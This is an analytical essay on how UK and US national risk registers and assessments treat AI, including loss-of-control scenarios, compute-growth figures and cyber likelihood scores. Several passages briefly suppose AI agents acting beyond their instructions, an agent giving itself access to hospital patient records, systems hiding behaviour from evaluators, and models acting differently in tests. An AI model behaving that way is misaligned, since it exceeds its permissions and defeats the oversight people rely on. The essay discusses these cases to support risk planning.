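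The format did not prevent anyone from writing AI scenarios. In Australia, 64 experts in AI and governance later used the UK's method to assess five national-scale AI threats, including unreliable actions by AI agents, according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The exercise shows that assessors can describe AI emergencies specifically enough to apply the method, though it does not prove that their scores were accurate.

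### The January 2025 edition

In the 2025 register, the Cabinet Office repeated the 2023 passage on AI, including the phrase "spanning chronic and acute risks" and the same two examples. It removed the mention of AI from the foreword and replaced the boxes with a table of 26 "drivers of chronic risk", grouped under seven themes. The technology and cybersecurity theme includes "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", alongside drivers such as end-to-end encryption and the dominance of global technology companies. Disinformation is listed separately under another theme.

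The AI entry could cover job losses, biased decisions and an AI system escaping human control. These risks have little in common except the technology, and different departments would work on them at very different speeds.

The table also shows that a subject can be both chronic and acute. Animal disease is one of the 26 drivers, yet four animal disease outbreaks have cells on the 2025 matrix. Plant pests, terrorism and cyber threats also appear in both places. The Cabinet Office could have treated AI the same way, with its slow effects in the table and one or more AI emergencies on the matrix. Under its new dynamic process, it could have added the emergencies at any time. None of the 11 changes it listed for the edition was about AI.

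The other addition explained why chronic risks need a different method. The Cabinet Office wrote that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes traditional probabilistic impact assessments "less effective". This is right for continuous pressures. AI-generated misinformation is already here, so its chance of occurring within the assessment period is 100%. The same is true of every pressure that has already begun, so likelihood scores cannot be used to compare them. Impact is also hard to score, because the harm accumulates for as long as the pressure lasts and an assessor has to decide what period to count.

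The explanation doesn't work for a sudden loss of control, because it makes sense to ask whether a specified incident will happen at least once in the next five years, even if experts give wildly different answers. The difficulty is deep uncertainty about the probability, which the Cabinet Office did not give as a reason for leaving AI off the matrix. Its argument was about slow pressures, but it was also applied to a fast emergency because both were grouped under "AI".

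AI could still affect the matrix indirectly. Jarvis explained that officials consider how chronic risks might change the likelihood and impact of acute ones. For instance, if AI helps criminals find weaknesses in hospital computers, the owner of that cyber risk can raise its likelihood score, which can move it to another cell. But this only works for emergencies that already have an entry, so it cannot add a loss-of-control scenario that nobody has written.

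For chronic risks, the Cabinet Office replaced probability scores with futures and systems thinking, which means exploring several ways events could develop and how changes in one area affect others. In January 2025 the resulting analysis was still classified, so the public could see that AI was on the list but not what officials had concluded about it. The government published its *Chronic risks analysis* that July, almost two years after promising a separate process in the 2023 register.

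## The UK Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025, which assessed AI without scores

The Cabinet Office wrote the *Chronic Risks Analysis* with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and long-term change. The UK government published it on 8 July 2025 as its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It covers the 26 chronic risks that the January register listed, under seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Only 25 have a published assessment, because officials were still reviewing their analysis of end-to-end encryption. None of the 25 has a score for likelihood or impact.

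### How officials assessed the risks

The UK government said, as it had in January, that it dropped probabilistic assessment because chronic risks are systemic and enduring. The government's *Futures Toolkit*, a guide to the techniques behind the new method, gives a fuller argument. Analysts can vary the assumptions in a forecasting model, such as the rate of economic growth, to get high, medium and low outcomes. But the model's description of how the whole system works stays fixed, so the model becomes less reliable over the longer term as the world changes. Futures thinking allows for change in the system itself.

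This argument suits AI better than the one about enduring pressures, because it describes something close to deep uncertainty. A model of the job market fitted to the past 30 years does not account for software that can do most office work. That is a reason to distrust any single model, but it does not justify doing without numbers. The Government Office for Science had itself taken a more moderate view in 2023. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often gets the pace of technology wrong, and said it is stronger when combined with qualitative insight.

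Officials assessed each chronic risk in three stages. First, they reviewed the literature and had academics and other departments challenge their reading of it. Next, they used existing government scenarios for the sections about the future, and ran workshops where none existed. Finally, they mapped impacts, drawing arrows between risks wherever one would directly worsen or lessen another.

The impact map is the nearest thing in the document to a ranking. The weakening of international institutions has the most arrows leading out, and state threats have the most arrows in total, including 11 that lead to acute risks. Officials did not name AI among the most connected risks. Each arrow counts once, whether the effect is slight or disastrous, so the totals indicate where a policy might have wide effects rather than which risk could do the most harm.

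### The AI chapter

The four-page AI chapter defines AI as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and decision-making. It focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The main concerns included in the definition are that AI could advance faster than safety measures, that people could misuse it, and that it could disrupt society and the economy.

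The section on current evidence mostly surveys harms that had already begun, including biased decisions, tampering with training data, convincing disinformation, fraud, and the production of child sexual abuse material. Officials thought frontier AI might assist workers more often than fully replace them, but that automation could still reduce income tax revenue. They listed groups that biased data could harm, jobs made up of repetitive tasks, and organisations exposed to less skilled cyber attackers as examples of vulnerabilities.

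The three example mitigations are the AI Security Institute; a laboratory for AI security research, announced in 2024; and the NHS AI Lab, which brought health services together with academics and technology companies. None deals with job losses, although the chapter on skills shortages covers employment programmes. Officials cautioned that the mitigations throughout the document might not represent current policy.

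The chapter's forward-looking part has four bullet points. In the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, and open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, officials were unsure how many jobs AI would displace or create, and whether countries would enter an arms race that made agreement on misuse harder. They did not date either period. They also did not list AI's future capability as an uncertainty, although it would affect all four points.

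A diagram at the end links AI to seven other risks, two of which are acute. AI could help attackers carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks, and frontier AI could help them design biological weapons for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament that the owners of acute risks have to take these links into account. The diagram shows that AI increases the danger from cyber attacks but not by how much, so the owner of a cyber risk would have to find that elsewhere.

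### The figure for computing power

The chapter gives only one number for the pace of AI, the growth rate of training compute, which is the amount of calculation developers use to train a model. Officials wrote that training compute "is currently doubling every 3-4 months" and repeated the figure in a highlighted line. They cited the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), whose expert panel had taken the figure from a 2018 analysis by OpenAI.

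The figure was once accurate. *AI and Compute*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a doubling time of 3.4 months for leading models between 2012 and 2018. Growth then slowed. *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updates regularly, reports that training compute for frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Officials could have found the slower rate before July 2025. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives growth of four to five times a year, and in 2022 the group had already reported a rate of about four times a year. The 2023 review itself says elsewhere that compute use at the frontier was doubling every six months.

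The difference sounds small, but it compounds. If compute doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Chronic Risks Analysis, fast end | 16 times | About 1,000,000 times |
| 4 months | Chronic Risks Analysis, slow end | 8 times | About 33,000 times |
| 5.2 months | Epoch AI, 2026 | 5 times | About 3,000 times |
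| 6 months | Compute review, second figure | 4 times | About 1,000 times |

Over five years, the official figure overstates growth by a factor of at least ten compared with the measured rate, and by more than 300 at the fast end of its range. The mistake had little effect on the chapter, because officials drew no conclusion from the number. They wrote that AI's capability had grown along with compute, citing systems that could pass exams and make images from text. These examples came from the Government Office for Science's own paper of October 2023, so they were almost two years old.

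An accurate doubling time would not have been enough either, because compute is an input and the register's readers need to know what AI systems will be able to do. The top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Nobody could have predicted that change from a steady trend in training compute.

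Officials could still have given a range. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs, which has grown by about 1.4 times a year, will reach its economic limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing made up for the lost growth, training compute would increase by about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Over five years, it would grow roughly 600-fold instead of 3,000-fold.

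The harder step is from compute to abilities, and for this the government could already use the 2023 paper's five scenarios for AI in 2030. The Government Office for Science built them from different assumptions about capability, ownership, safety, use and geopolitics. In "AI disappoints", systems still need close supervision and struggle with tasks that have several steps. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company releases a system that can complete almost any cognitive task, and evaluators cannot tell whether the system is hiding some of its behaviour. The other three involve autonomous open-source agents that surprise everyone, automation that disrupts the workforce, and widespread criminal misuse of moderately capable systems.

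The UK Government (2023) added the full scenarios report to its page of frontier AI papers in April 2025, ten weeks before it published the Chronic Risks Analysis. Its AI chapter includes none of the report's five scenarios, although the new method allowed officials to draw on existing scenarios and these would have shown readers a range of AI capability without assigning probabilities.

### No mention of loss of control

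The AI chapter does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is the remark in the definition about AI advancing faster than safety measures, which could refer to many other failures.

The Government Office for Science had already covered the subject in a 2023 paper, which lists eight categories of future risk. One is loss of human control followed by harmful actions from an autonomous model. Another is overreliance on AI systems that people can no longer unpick, which is the gradual form of the same danger. The paper also concludes that there was too little evidence to rule out AI threatening human existence, though many experts thought this very unlikely.

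Officials gave no reason. They may have wanted to avoid a disputed subject in a document for businesses and local planners, or they may have thought the specialist AI register covered it. Three months later, according to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke publicly about the need to examine risks from autonomous systems that might evade human control.

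The omission became more awkward in February 2026, when Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He answered that the Chronic Risks Analysis incorporated the challenges of AI, and referred to the separate AI register. The Analysis contains nothing on loss of control, and the AI register is not a public part of the emergency planning system.

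### The futures wheel

The Chronic Risks Analysis includes an exercise for organisations that want to apply it to themselves. A group picks several chronic risks, writes short scenarios that combine them, and keeps the most challenging one. The group then fills in a futures wheel, a diagram of concentric rings with the scenario at its centre, working outwards. The first ring holds direct consequences two to three years ahead, the second holds the consequences of those at three to five years, and the third covers years five to 20.

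The document's example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. Criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and attacks become more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their networks, but too few workers have the skills, so many firms remain exposed. The example ends there, before the first ring.

The middle column below shows how a group at a food distributor might continue it. The right-hand column starts from a different assumption, which is plausible because the chapter on skills suggests that AI could gradually replace software coders and analysts.

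| Ring | Skilled defenders stay scarce | AI takes over much of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 years | Salaries rise and small firms cannot compete for staff | Firms buy automated tools and hire fewer specialists |
| 3–5 years | Criminals concentrate on small suppliers, and insurers stop covering them | Most firms use the same few products, so one flaw exposes thousands |
| 5–20 years | Large firms buy only from other large firms | Few people can run a network when the tools fail |

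The group would then identify possible measures and choose its top three. Practising how to take orders and restore data without the main network would help in both columns, while a recruitment drive would help mainly in the first. The best argument for the exercise is that a planner can learn this without knowing which column is more likely.

The timing of the rings is less useful. The dates are a convention, and the UK Government's *Futures Wheels* (2024), a worksheet for people running the exercise, uses different ones: within a year, two to five years, and five to 15 years or more. Because the organisers fix the dates in advance, the group does not have to ask how fast one consequence leads to the next, which may be the most important question for AI. At the measured rate, training compute grows about 3,000-fold before the outer ring begins, and that ring treats the following 15 years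 as a single period.

The instructions also tell groups not to dwell on utopias or dystopias, since the future "will most likely be a mix" of good and bad. This is sensible advice for a workshop, but it is also a judgement about likelihood. It would tend to steer a group away from considering a severe loss of control, even though the same page encourages people not to reject anything as too improbable.

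### Planning without scores

The format has advantages for AI. Officials could describe job losses that might take 15 years, which a five-year matrix cannot cover, and could show AI affecting fraud, cyber attacks and disinformation together. They also avoided inventing a probability that experts would have disputed. However, the AI chapter is thinner than the format required. It has only one or two sentences on each possible development and describes no alternative futures.

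Other weaknesses do come from the format. A minister who could fund only one programme could not tell from the document whether AI deserves the money more than plant pests or demographic change. It also sets no condition that would oblige a department to act, and its AI chapter contains no event to rehearse or warning sign to watch for. Scenario planners can supply warning signs without estimating probabilities, for example by agreeing in advance what a department will do if an AI system passes a particular test.

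Nobody can check most of the chapter against events either. No outcome would disprove a claim that disinformation "could" increase mistrust at some unstated time. The 2023 scenarios are easier to test because they describe particular abilities that AI would have by 2030. The "AI disappoints" scenario, for example, assumed that developers would not get far beyond the systems of 2023, and the rise in Epoch AI's index since 2024 is already strong evidence against it.

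### The next edition

Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the document, called it a snapshot and wrote that the government planned a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until July 2029. The two editions could therefore be four years apart, and at the current rate training compute would grow about 600-fold in that time. Officials update the acute risks several times a year but did not commit to doing the same for the chronic ones.

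No new edition of the analysis had appeared by July 2026. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), came out with that year's register and still relied on the 2025 analysis. Its paragraph on AI covers jobs, social trust, cyber attacks on supply chains and deepfakes, and again leaves out loss of control. The review of the NSRA's method was still under way, with changes due from 2027.

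## The UK in 2026, with AI in the cyber scores and loss of control unscored

The Cabinet Office published a new National Risk Register on 14 July 2026 and announced seven new risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Darren Jones told Parliament that the update was necessary because AI was spreading and critical infrastructure increasingly depended on computer systems. But none of the additions the government named is an AI emergency. The government treats AI as something that makes other emergencies, mainly cyber attacks, more likely or more harmful.

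The official lists of new risks differ slightly. The Cabinet Office's press release names cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, along with a digital resilience failure and interference in the democratic process. Its guide, issued with the register, adds accidental disruption of data infrastructure, damage to the gas transmission network and serious disruption to the criminal justice system, but omits the attack on police systems. Together, the documents name eight new risks. Officials may have counted linked scenarios differently, since the register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

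### How AI affects the scores

The guide still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The word "manifest" could matter most for AI. If an AI agent shut down a data centre, that would be a manifestation of the chronic risk, so the owner of the data centre risk could include it in their assessment. But that owner would probably write about restoring the data centre and leave out how to regain control of the agent.

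Risk owners judge the likelihood of malicious risks from the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability. AI mainly changes capability and vulnerability. According to the guide, AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to entry. More groups can then attempt attacks that once needed experts.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security, has a similar view. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

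AI can also increase the harm that an emergency does. As background to the new entry on digital resilience failure, the Cabinet Office wrote that advances in technology and AI have left the country reliant on vulnerable systems. For instance, an outage would disrupt more of a hospital's work if it used an AI system to schedule its operating theatres than if staff kept the schedule on paper.

The entry on democratic interference may cover another harm that AI makes worse. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a description that doesn't mention AI but includes "deterioration of the online information space", along with attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates and leaks of hacked material. In 2023 and 2025, the government gave misinformation as one of its two examples of harm from AI in a passage on chronic risks. Part of that problem now belongs to an acute risk, which makes sense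 because a false story that spreads the night before an election leaves little time for a correction.

### The new cyber scenarios

In the data infrastructure scenario, attackers break into one or more colocation data centres, where many organisations keep their servers. They steal customer information, intellectual property or operational details. Recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years.

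In the water scenario, an attacker puts destructive malware into a water company's control systems, and the company can no longer monitor or operate its equipment. A large population loses water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. The attack on police systems compromises investigations and prosecutions, endangers staff and cuts officers off from intelligence. Its worst effects last several days.

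All three attacks have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Accidents that affect some of the same systems have higher impact scores in the guide's matrix.

| Scenario | Cause | Likelihood | Assessment period | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attack | 5–25% | Two years | Moderate (3) |
| National disruption to data infrastructure | Accident | 5–25% | Five years | Significant (4) |
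| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Attack | 5–25% | Two years | Moderate (3) |
| Water infrastructure failure | Accident | 5–25% | Five years | Catastrophic (5) |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Attack | 5–25% | Two years | Moderate (3) |
| Digital resilience failure | Accident | 5–25% | Five years | Significant (4) |

The water scenarios may be two steps apart because the accident would affect more people, or because engineers might be able to run the plant by hand after an attack but not after a physical failure. Or the owner may have judged that today's attackers lack the skill to do as much damage as a major accident. In that case, AI could raise the impact score, because better tools could let less skilled attackers do that much damage. AI would make much less difference if the gap comes from the layout of the plants and pipes.

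On the summary matrix, all the cyber attacks share the number 11, at moderate impact and 5–25% likelihood. According to The Record, a cyber security news site, an earlier edition also grouped attacks on different sectors under one "moderate" impact score. The government now warns that AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch, but their impact score is the same on both grids.

### Why the range for a digital outage is so wide

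The likelihood of the digital resilience failure ranges from 1% to over 25%, and its impact ranges from moderate to catastrophic. Each range extends one band either side of the risk's score and probably comes from the error bars on the risk's own page.

A margin of one band is modest on a five-point scale, but each band spans a wide range of likelihoods or losses. At the bottom of the scales, a 1% chance of losing £100 million over five years is an expected loss of £1 million. Where the top bands begin, a 25% chance of losing £10 billion is an expected loss of £2.5 billion, which is 2,500 times as much. The top bands also extend well beyond those figures.

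The uncertainty is justified. The government drew lessons from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, but one case is a poor guide to how often such failures happen. The harm would also depend on which product failed, how many organisations used it and whether engineers could repair it remotely.

The entry is relevant to loss of control because the Cabinet Office scored a risk despite this much uncertainty. The department could have published a loss-of-control scenario with similarly long error bars, though these might need to be longer because experts disagree more deeply about AI than about software outages.

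### How much of a score is due to AI

A reader cannot tell from the published scores how much AI contributes to them. To measure that contribution, an assessor would have to estimate the likelihood and impact of the same attack without AI and compare the two results. The register's format allows only one score per axis, and the new scenarios have no earlier score to serve as a baseline.

The bands are also wide enough that a large change in likelihood can leave the score unchanged. If AI raised the two-year chance of an attack from 6% to 24%, the attack would be four times as likely but would still score 4. The summary matrix hides more, because it averages the scores of several attacks.

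AI also helps defenders, so an unchanged likelihood could conceal two large effects. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that two government pilots, involving eighteen departments, had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, where programmers store software. If AI made attackers twice as capable while defenders used it to remove the weaknesses that attackers needed, the likelihood might hardly change. It would then depend on defenders keeping up, which is useful for a minister to know when deciding whether to extend the pilots.

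The NCSC does state AI's effects in probability language. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more state and non-state groups the ability to break into computer systems. It also judged that using AI in critical infrastructure "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to attack. On the intelligence yardstick, those phrases mean 80–90% and 95–100%. These are probabilities that the threat will grow, so a risk owner still has to estimate by how much.

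The Cabinet Office may already have better information, since it requires risk owners to provide evidence of how chronic risks affect their scenarios. For each cyber risk, it could publish a short explanation of whether AI had changed the score, in which direction and through which assumption. A planner would learn more from even a statement such as "AI raised our estimate from the lower half of the band to the upper half" than from a score of 4.

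### The warning of November 2026

Richard Horne, the chief executive of the NCSC, warned on 3 November 2026 that the UK was likely to face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. His warning covers almost the same two years as the cyber scores the Cabinet Office published in July. "Likely" means 55–75% on the intelligence yardstick, while the register's band of 5–25% corresponds to "highly unlikely". The headlines of ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) and the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), were both firmer than Horne's "likely".

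Both assessments can be right, because an attack and a reasonable worst-case scenario are different events. Horne was describing the method of attack, while the Cabinet Office's scores depend on the consequences. If AI-powered malware entered a water company's network and engineers removed it within an hour, Horne's prediction would have come true but the register's scenario would not have happened. Attackers could also cause that scenario without AI.

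Attacks on infrastructure are already routine. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and it believed that states were linked to about three-quarters of them. Horne gave these figures in an earlier lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, which reported them in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

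At that rate, about 400 incidents would occur in two years. If each had the same independent chance of turning into a particular worst-case scenario, a chance between 1 in 7,800 and 1 in 1,400 would give that scenario a 5–25% likelihood over the two years. Real incidents vary far too much for this to be a forecast, but it shows how a country can have four incidents a week and still rate a severe attack as unlikely.

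The same model illustrates how AI could affect the scores. If AI doubled the number of incidents without making any of them worse, a 10% chance of the scenario would become 19%, which still scores 4, but a 15% chance would become 28%, which scores 5. AI could also make each incident more dangerous, which would raise the likelihood further.

Horne's warning gives risk owners a reason to check their assumptions about capability and especially vulnerability, though it does not show that the July scores were wrong. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap". The NCSC is concerned that AI can find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have left in place for years. If so, the likelihood of a severe attack depends partly on how quickly organisations repair or replace old systems, which the government can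 influence more easily than the progress of AI.

### The request to add loss of control

Unlike loss of control, cyber attacks already had entries in the register that risk owners could revise. In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Jarvis answered on 25 February without saying yes or no. He wrote that the government keeps every risk under review so that the register has "the most appropriate scenarios to inform emergency preparedness and resilience activity".

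In the rest of his answer, Jarvis referred Mohamed to the Chronic Risks Analysis and to the science department's AI risk register. He said the register includes loss-of-control scenarios and covers the full range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

This is the clearest official confirmation that someone in government has written loss-of-control scenarios, but the answer did not cover how many the team had written, how severe they were, or whether they had scores. Little else is public about the AI register, which the Central AI Risk Function maintains.

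If the department uses the NSRA's bands and assessment periods, the Cabinet Office could transfer a scenario to the NSRA fairly easily and compare it with a pandemic or a power cut. Otherwise, the scenario would need a new assessment. Either way, a separate register would be of little use to a local resilience forum that works from the NSRA unless officials also gave the forum the AI scenarios.

When the government published the 2026 register in July, it did not name loss of control among the additions. The Cabinet Office's progress report of the same day discussed AI under "longer term challenges", separately from its snapshot of risks for 2026 and beyond, which covered summer heat, winter weather and energy prices. Officials also listed examples of the past year's emergencies that needed a response from several departments, including storms, terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and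 a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. None of these examples was an AI incident. The lack of past cases may help explain why the report still treated AI as a longer-term challenge.

### Planning for an unscored emergency

Less than three months later, the government announced that it was preparing for this kind of emergency. In his statement of 12 October, Narayan said there was a growing risk of serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions, because people were using agents more widely and with less oversight. He promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents. The NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were helping to develop the plans.

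This is planning for an acute risk. Under the test Jarvis set in February, a scenario belongs in the register if it helps with emergency preparedness, and a loss-of-control scenario would now help. Officials had most of the parts of an entry, but those parts were in different places and some lacked figures.

| Part of a register entry | What ministers and officials had said by October 2026 |
|---|---|
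| Scenario | The AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios |
| Likelihood | Growing, with no figure |
| Impact | Serious harm that could develop "quicker and wider" than other major incidents, with no figure |
| Owner | Three bodies are helping with the plans, but the statement names no lead department |
| Response | Find out what went wrong, contain it and support those affected |

The most practical problem may be that no department owns the risk. The UK manages emergencies through lead departments, each responsible for identifying, planning for and responding to the risks in its area. An AI incident could begin at a technology company, spread through the health service and require the NCSC's help to contain. Officials would lose time if they had to choose a lead department during the incident. An entry in the NSRA would have required them to choose one beforehand.

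The government did not need a likelihood score to begin. Reviews after Covid-19 had urged officials to put more weight on impact and preparedness, and the October plans are consistent with that advice. A score becomes more useful when departments compete for money. For example, the government is also spending about £1 billion on health protection measures under its pandemic strategy. The Treasury would struggle to compare the benefits of that spending with those of an AI response team if likelihood and impact estimates had been published only for pandemic risk.

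Existing exercises will test some of the same capabilities. The government plans to run Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, which it calls the largest home defence exercise in decades, in 2027. It will test how ministers and officials would handle hybrid attacks on the UK, which could include cyber attacks on power grids and sabotage of undersea cables. The exercise could reveal whether departments can cope when several services fail at once, whatever the cause. But in a hybrid attack a hostile state is responsible, and ministers can try to deter it or negotiate with it. With an escaped AI agent, they might first have to establish whether anyone was directing it, then persuade a company, possibly abroad, to shut it down.

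### Evidence that could support a score

The October announcements could eventually lead to some of the evidence needed for a score. Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations would better understand and guard against loss of control. One idea was to identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office said the aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and that it would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

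In a near miss, an AI agent might give itself access to a hospital's patient records before staff notice and stop it. Reports of such cases would show assessors how often agents exceed their instructions, which safeguards stop them and how long people take to notice.

Assessors would still need to estimate how many near misses occur for every serious incident, and the ratio could change with each generation of AI. Reports could also rise simply because more organisations were using agents or staff had become better at spotting problems. The count would be most useful alongside figures for how many agents were running and what they were allowed to do. Narayan did not say whether AI developers would have to report near misses from their own tests, which might give earlier warning than incidents at hospitals and water companies.

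The AI Security Institute's research is another source of evidence. In March 2026 Narayan said that the institute was studying the abilities that could help AI evade human control and models' tendency to take misaligned actions, meaning those that conflict with what people want from the models. These correspond quite closely to the capability and intent that owners assess for malicious risks. The third element, vulnerability, would be weaknesses in the networks of essential services.

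The Cabinet Office could therefore adapt its method for terrorism and cyber attacks to loss of control, even though loss of control doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It would probably also use the shorter two-year period, which it chose because malicious threats can change quickly, as AI can. Propensity would be the hardest element to judge, because a model may behave differently in tests than in use, and its developer may replace it well before the two years are over.

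## Two United States assessments that were expected to state likelihood and impact

The UK government decided for itself whether AI needed a score. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2022 that called for estimates of how likely global catastrophes are, and in 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess the risks of AI to power, water and other essential services. The assessment under the 2022 law gave no likelihood for AI. Agencies wrote 17 assessments under the 2023 order, and only one identified how likely the risks it covered were.

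### What the 2022 Act asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act covers larger dangers than a national risk register does. The U.S. Code describes them as events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Secretary of Homeland Security must report on them to Congress every ten years, and the first report was due by December 2023. It had to include "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years", with separate estimates for likelihood and consequences. Existential risk here means the potential for human extinction.

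The Act also calls for separate estimates for the most concerning individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition it does not attach to the cumulative estimate. Congress also asked for a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether the risk would rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

Thirty years is six times the longest assessment period in the UK register. At a constant yearly chance of 0.1%, an event has a 0.5% chance of happening within five years and a 3% chance within 30. The longer period suits rare natural disasters and lets assessors include AI dangers that would require much more capable systems than today's. But it also requires them to consider how AI capabilities might develop into the 2050s, even though experts cannot agree on the next five years.

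RAND, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the assessment through a centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It announced the results on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (RAND, 2024). The full report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviews unclassified research on six hazards. The Act mentions threats from "emerging technologies" but does not name AI. The researchers took the phrase to mean AI and synthetic biology, and they covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

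| Hazard | What the summary gives for likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet impact | An average interval for each of three sizes | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
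| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| Supervolcano | About 1 in 15,000 per year | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but an incomplete record |

AI was therefore not the only hazard without a figure, and the range for nuclear war is too wide to help a planner much. Willis and colleagues also leave the cumulative estimate out of their list of tasks, although the Act made no exception for it. In their summary, they say only that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade.

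### Asteroids, a hazard with a physical record

Assessors have good evidence about asteroids. Craters record past impacts, telescopes track many of the objects that could hit the Earth, and physicists can calculate the energy of a collision. Willis and colleagues could therefore give an average interval between impacts for each size of asteroid. The last column below gives the chance of at least one impact over the Act's 30 years, calculated from each interval, *T*, as 1 − e^(−30/*T*). This assumes that impacts arrive independently and at a constant rate.

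| Diameter | Area of devastation | Average interval | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 metres | A city | 100 years | 26% |
| About 300 metres | A country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| About 3,000 metres | The whole world | 10 million years | 0.0003% |

These are chances of an impact anywhere on Earth, including the oceans, so the chance that a small asteroid destroys a city is far lower than 26%. The intervals are also uncertain by a factor of about two, according to a chart that the RAND report reproduces. The 30-year chance for a small asteroid could be anywhere from 14% to 45%. But the order of the three rows would stay the same, because the intervals differ by factors of 100 or more. A government can decide how much to spend on each size without knowing the exact rates.

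Astronomers have found most of the asteroids more than a kilometre across that could hit the Earth, and none of them poses a risk for at least a century. The chance of a global disaster from an asteroid in the next 30 years is therefore lower than the long-run average, although comets are harder to find in time.

The record for supervolcanoes is poorer. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the most recent 26,000 years ago, and erosion or burial has probably hidden others. That was still enough to estimate a yearly probability, which works out to about 0.2% over 30 years. For AI, researchers have no past catastrophes to count and no agreed way to survey the systems that might cause one.

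### Why the researchers gave no number for AI

Willis and colleagues explained in a section of their report why they did not focus on probabilities. They argued that evidence is sparse for many of the six hazards and that AI is an entirely new one. Structured elicitation, a formal way of collecting and combining experts' judgements, can often make up for missing data, but they thought it would probably fall short for a hazard this new or poorly understood. They expected to have low confidence in any estimate for the foreseeable future.

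This is a good reason to distrust a point estimate, but they could have published a wide range, as they did for nuclear war. For both hazards, the evidence on likelihood was a collection of conflicting expert opinions. They cited surveys in which AI researchers had put percentages on an AI catastrophe, but only in the AI chapter and not in the summary table. A reader who sees only the summary would learn how much the experts disagree about nuclear war but not about AI.

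The researchers' other argument was that the six hazards involve such different processes and evidence that a focus on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". People often multiply probability by consequence to rank different risks, and in such a ranking an astronomer's estimate from thousands of observations would look as solid as an AI researcher's guess. This objection applies to ranking the hazards by a single product, but Congress had asked for likelihood and consequences separately, which would have kept more of the information.

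Instead of giving probabilities, the researchers described how each hazard could come about, what it could do, how the risk might change and what people could do about it. They considered four types of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. The last two matter for AI, which could do great harm to a society without killing many people.

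This approach lets a planner work on one part of a danger without knowing the overall probability. For example, the AI chapter describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it proposed new molecules for chemical weapons. An attacker would still have to make the molecules, which is a separate and difficult step. A government could therefore tighten controls on laboratories and suppliers, whatever it thought about the chance of an attack.

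### A grid without likelihood

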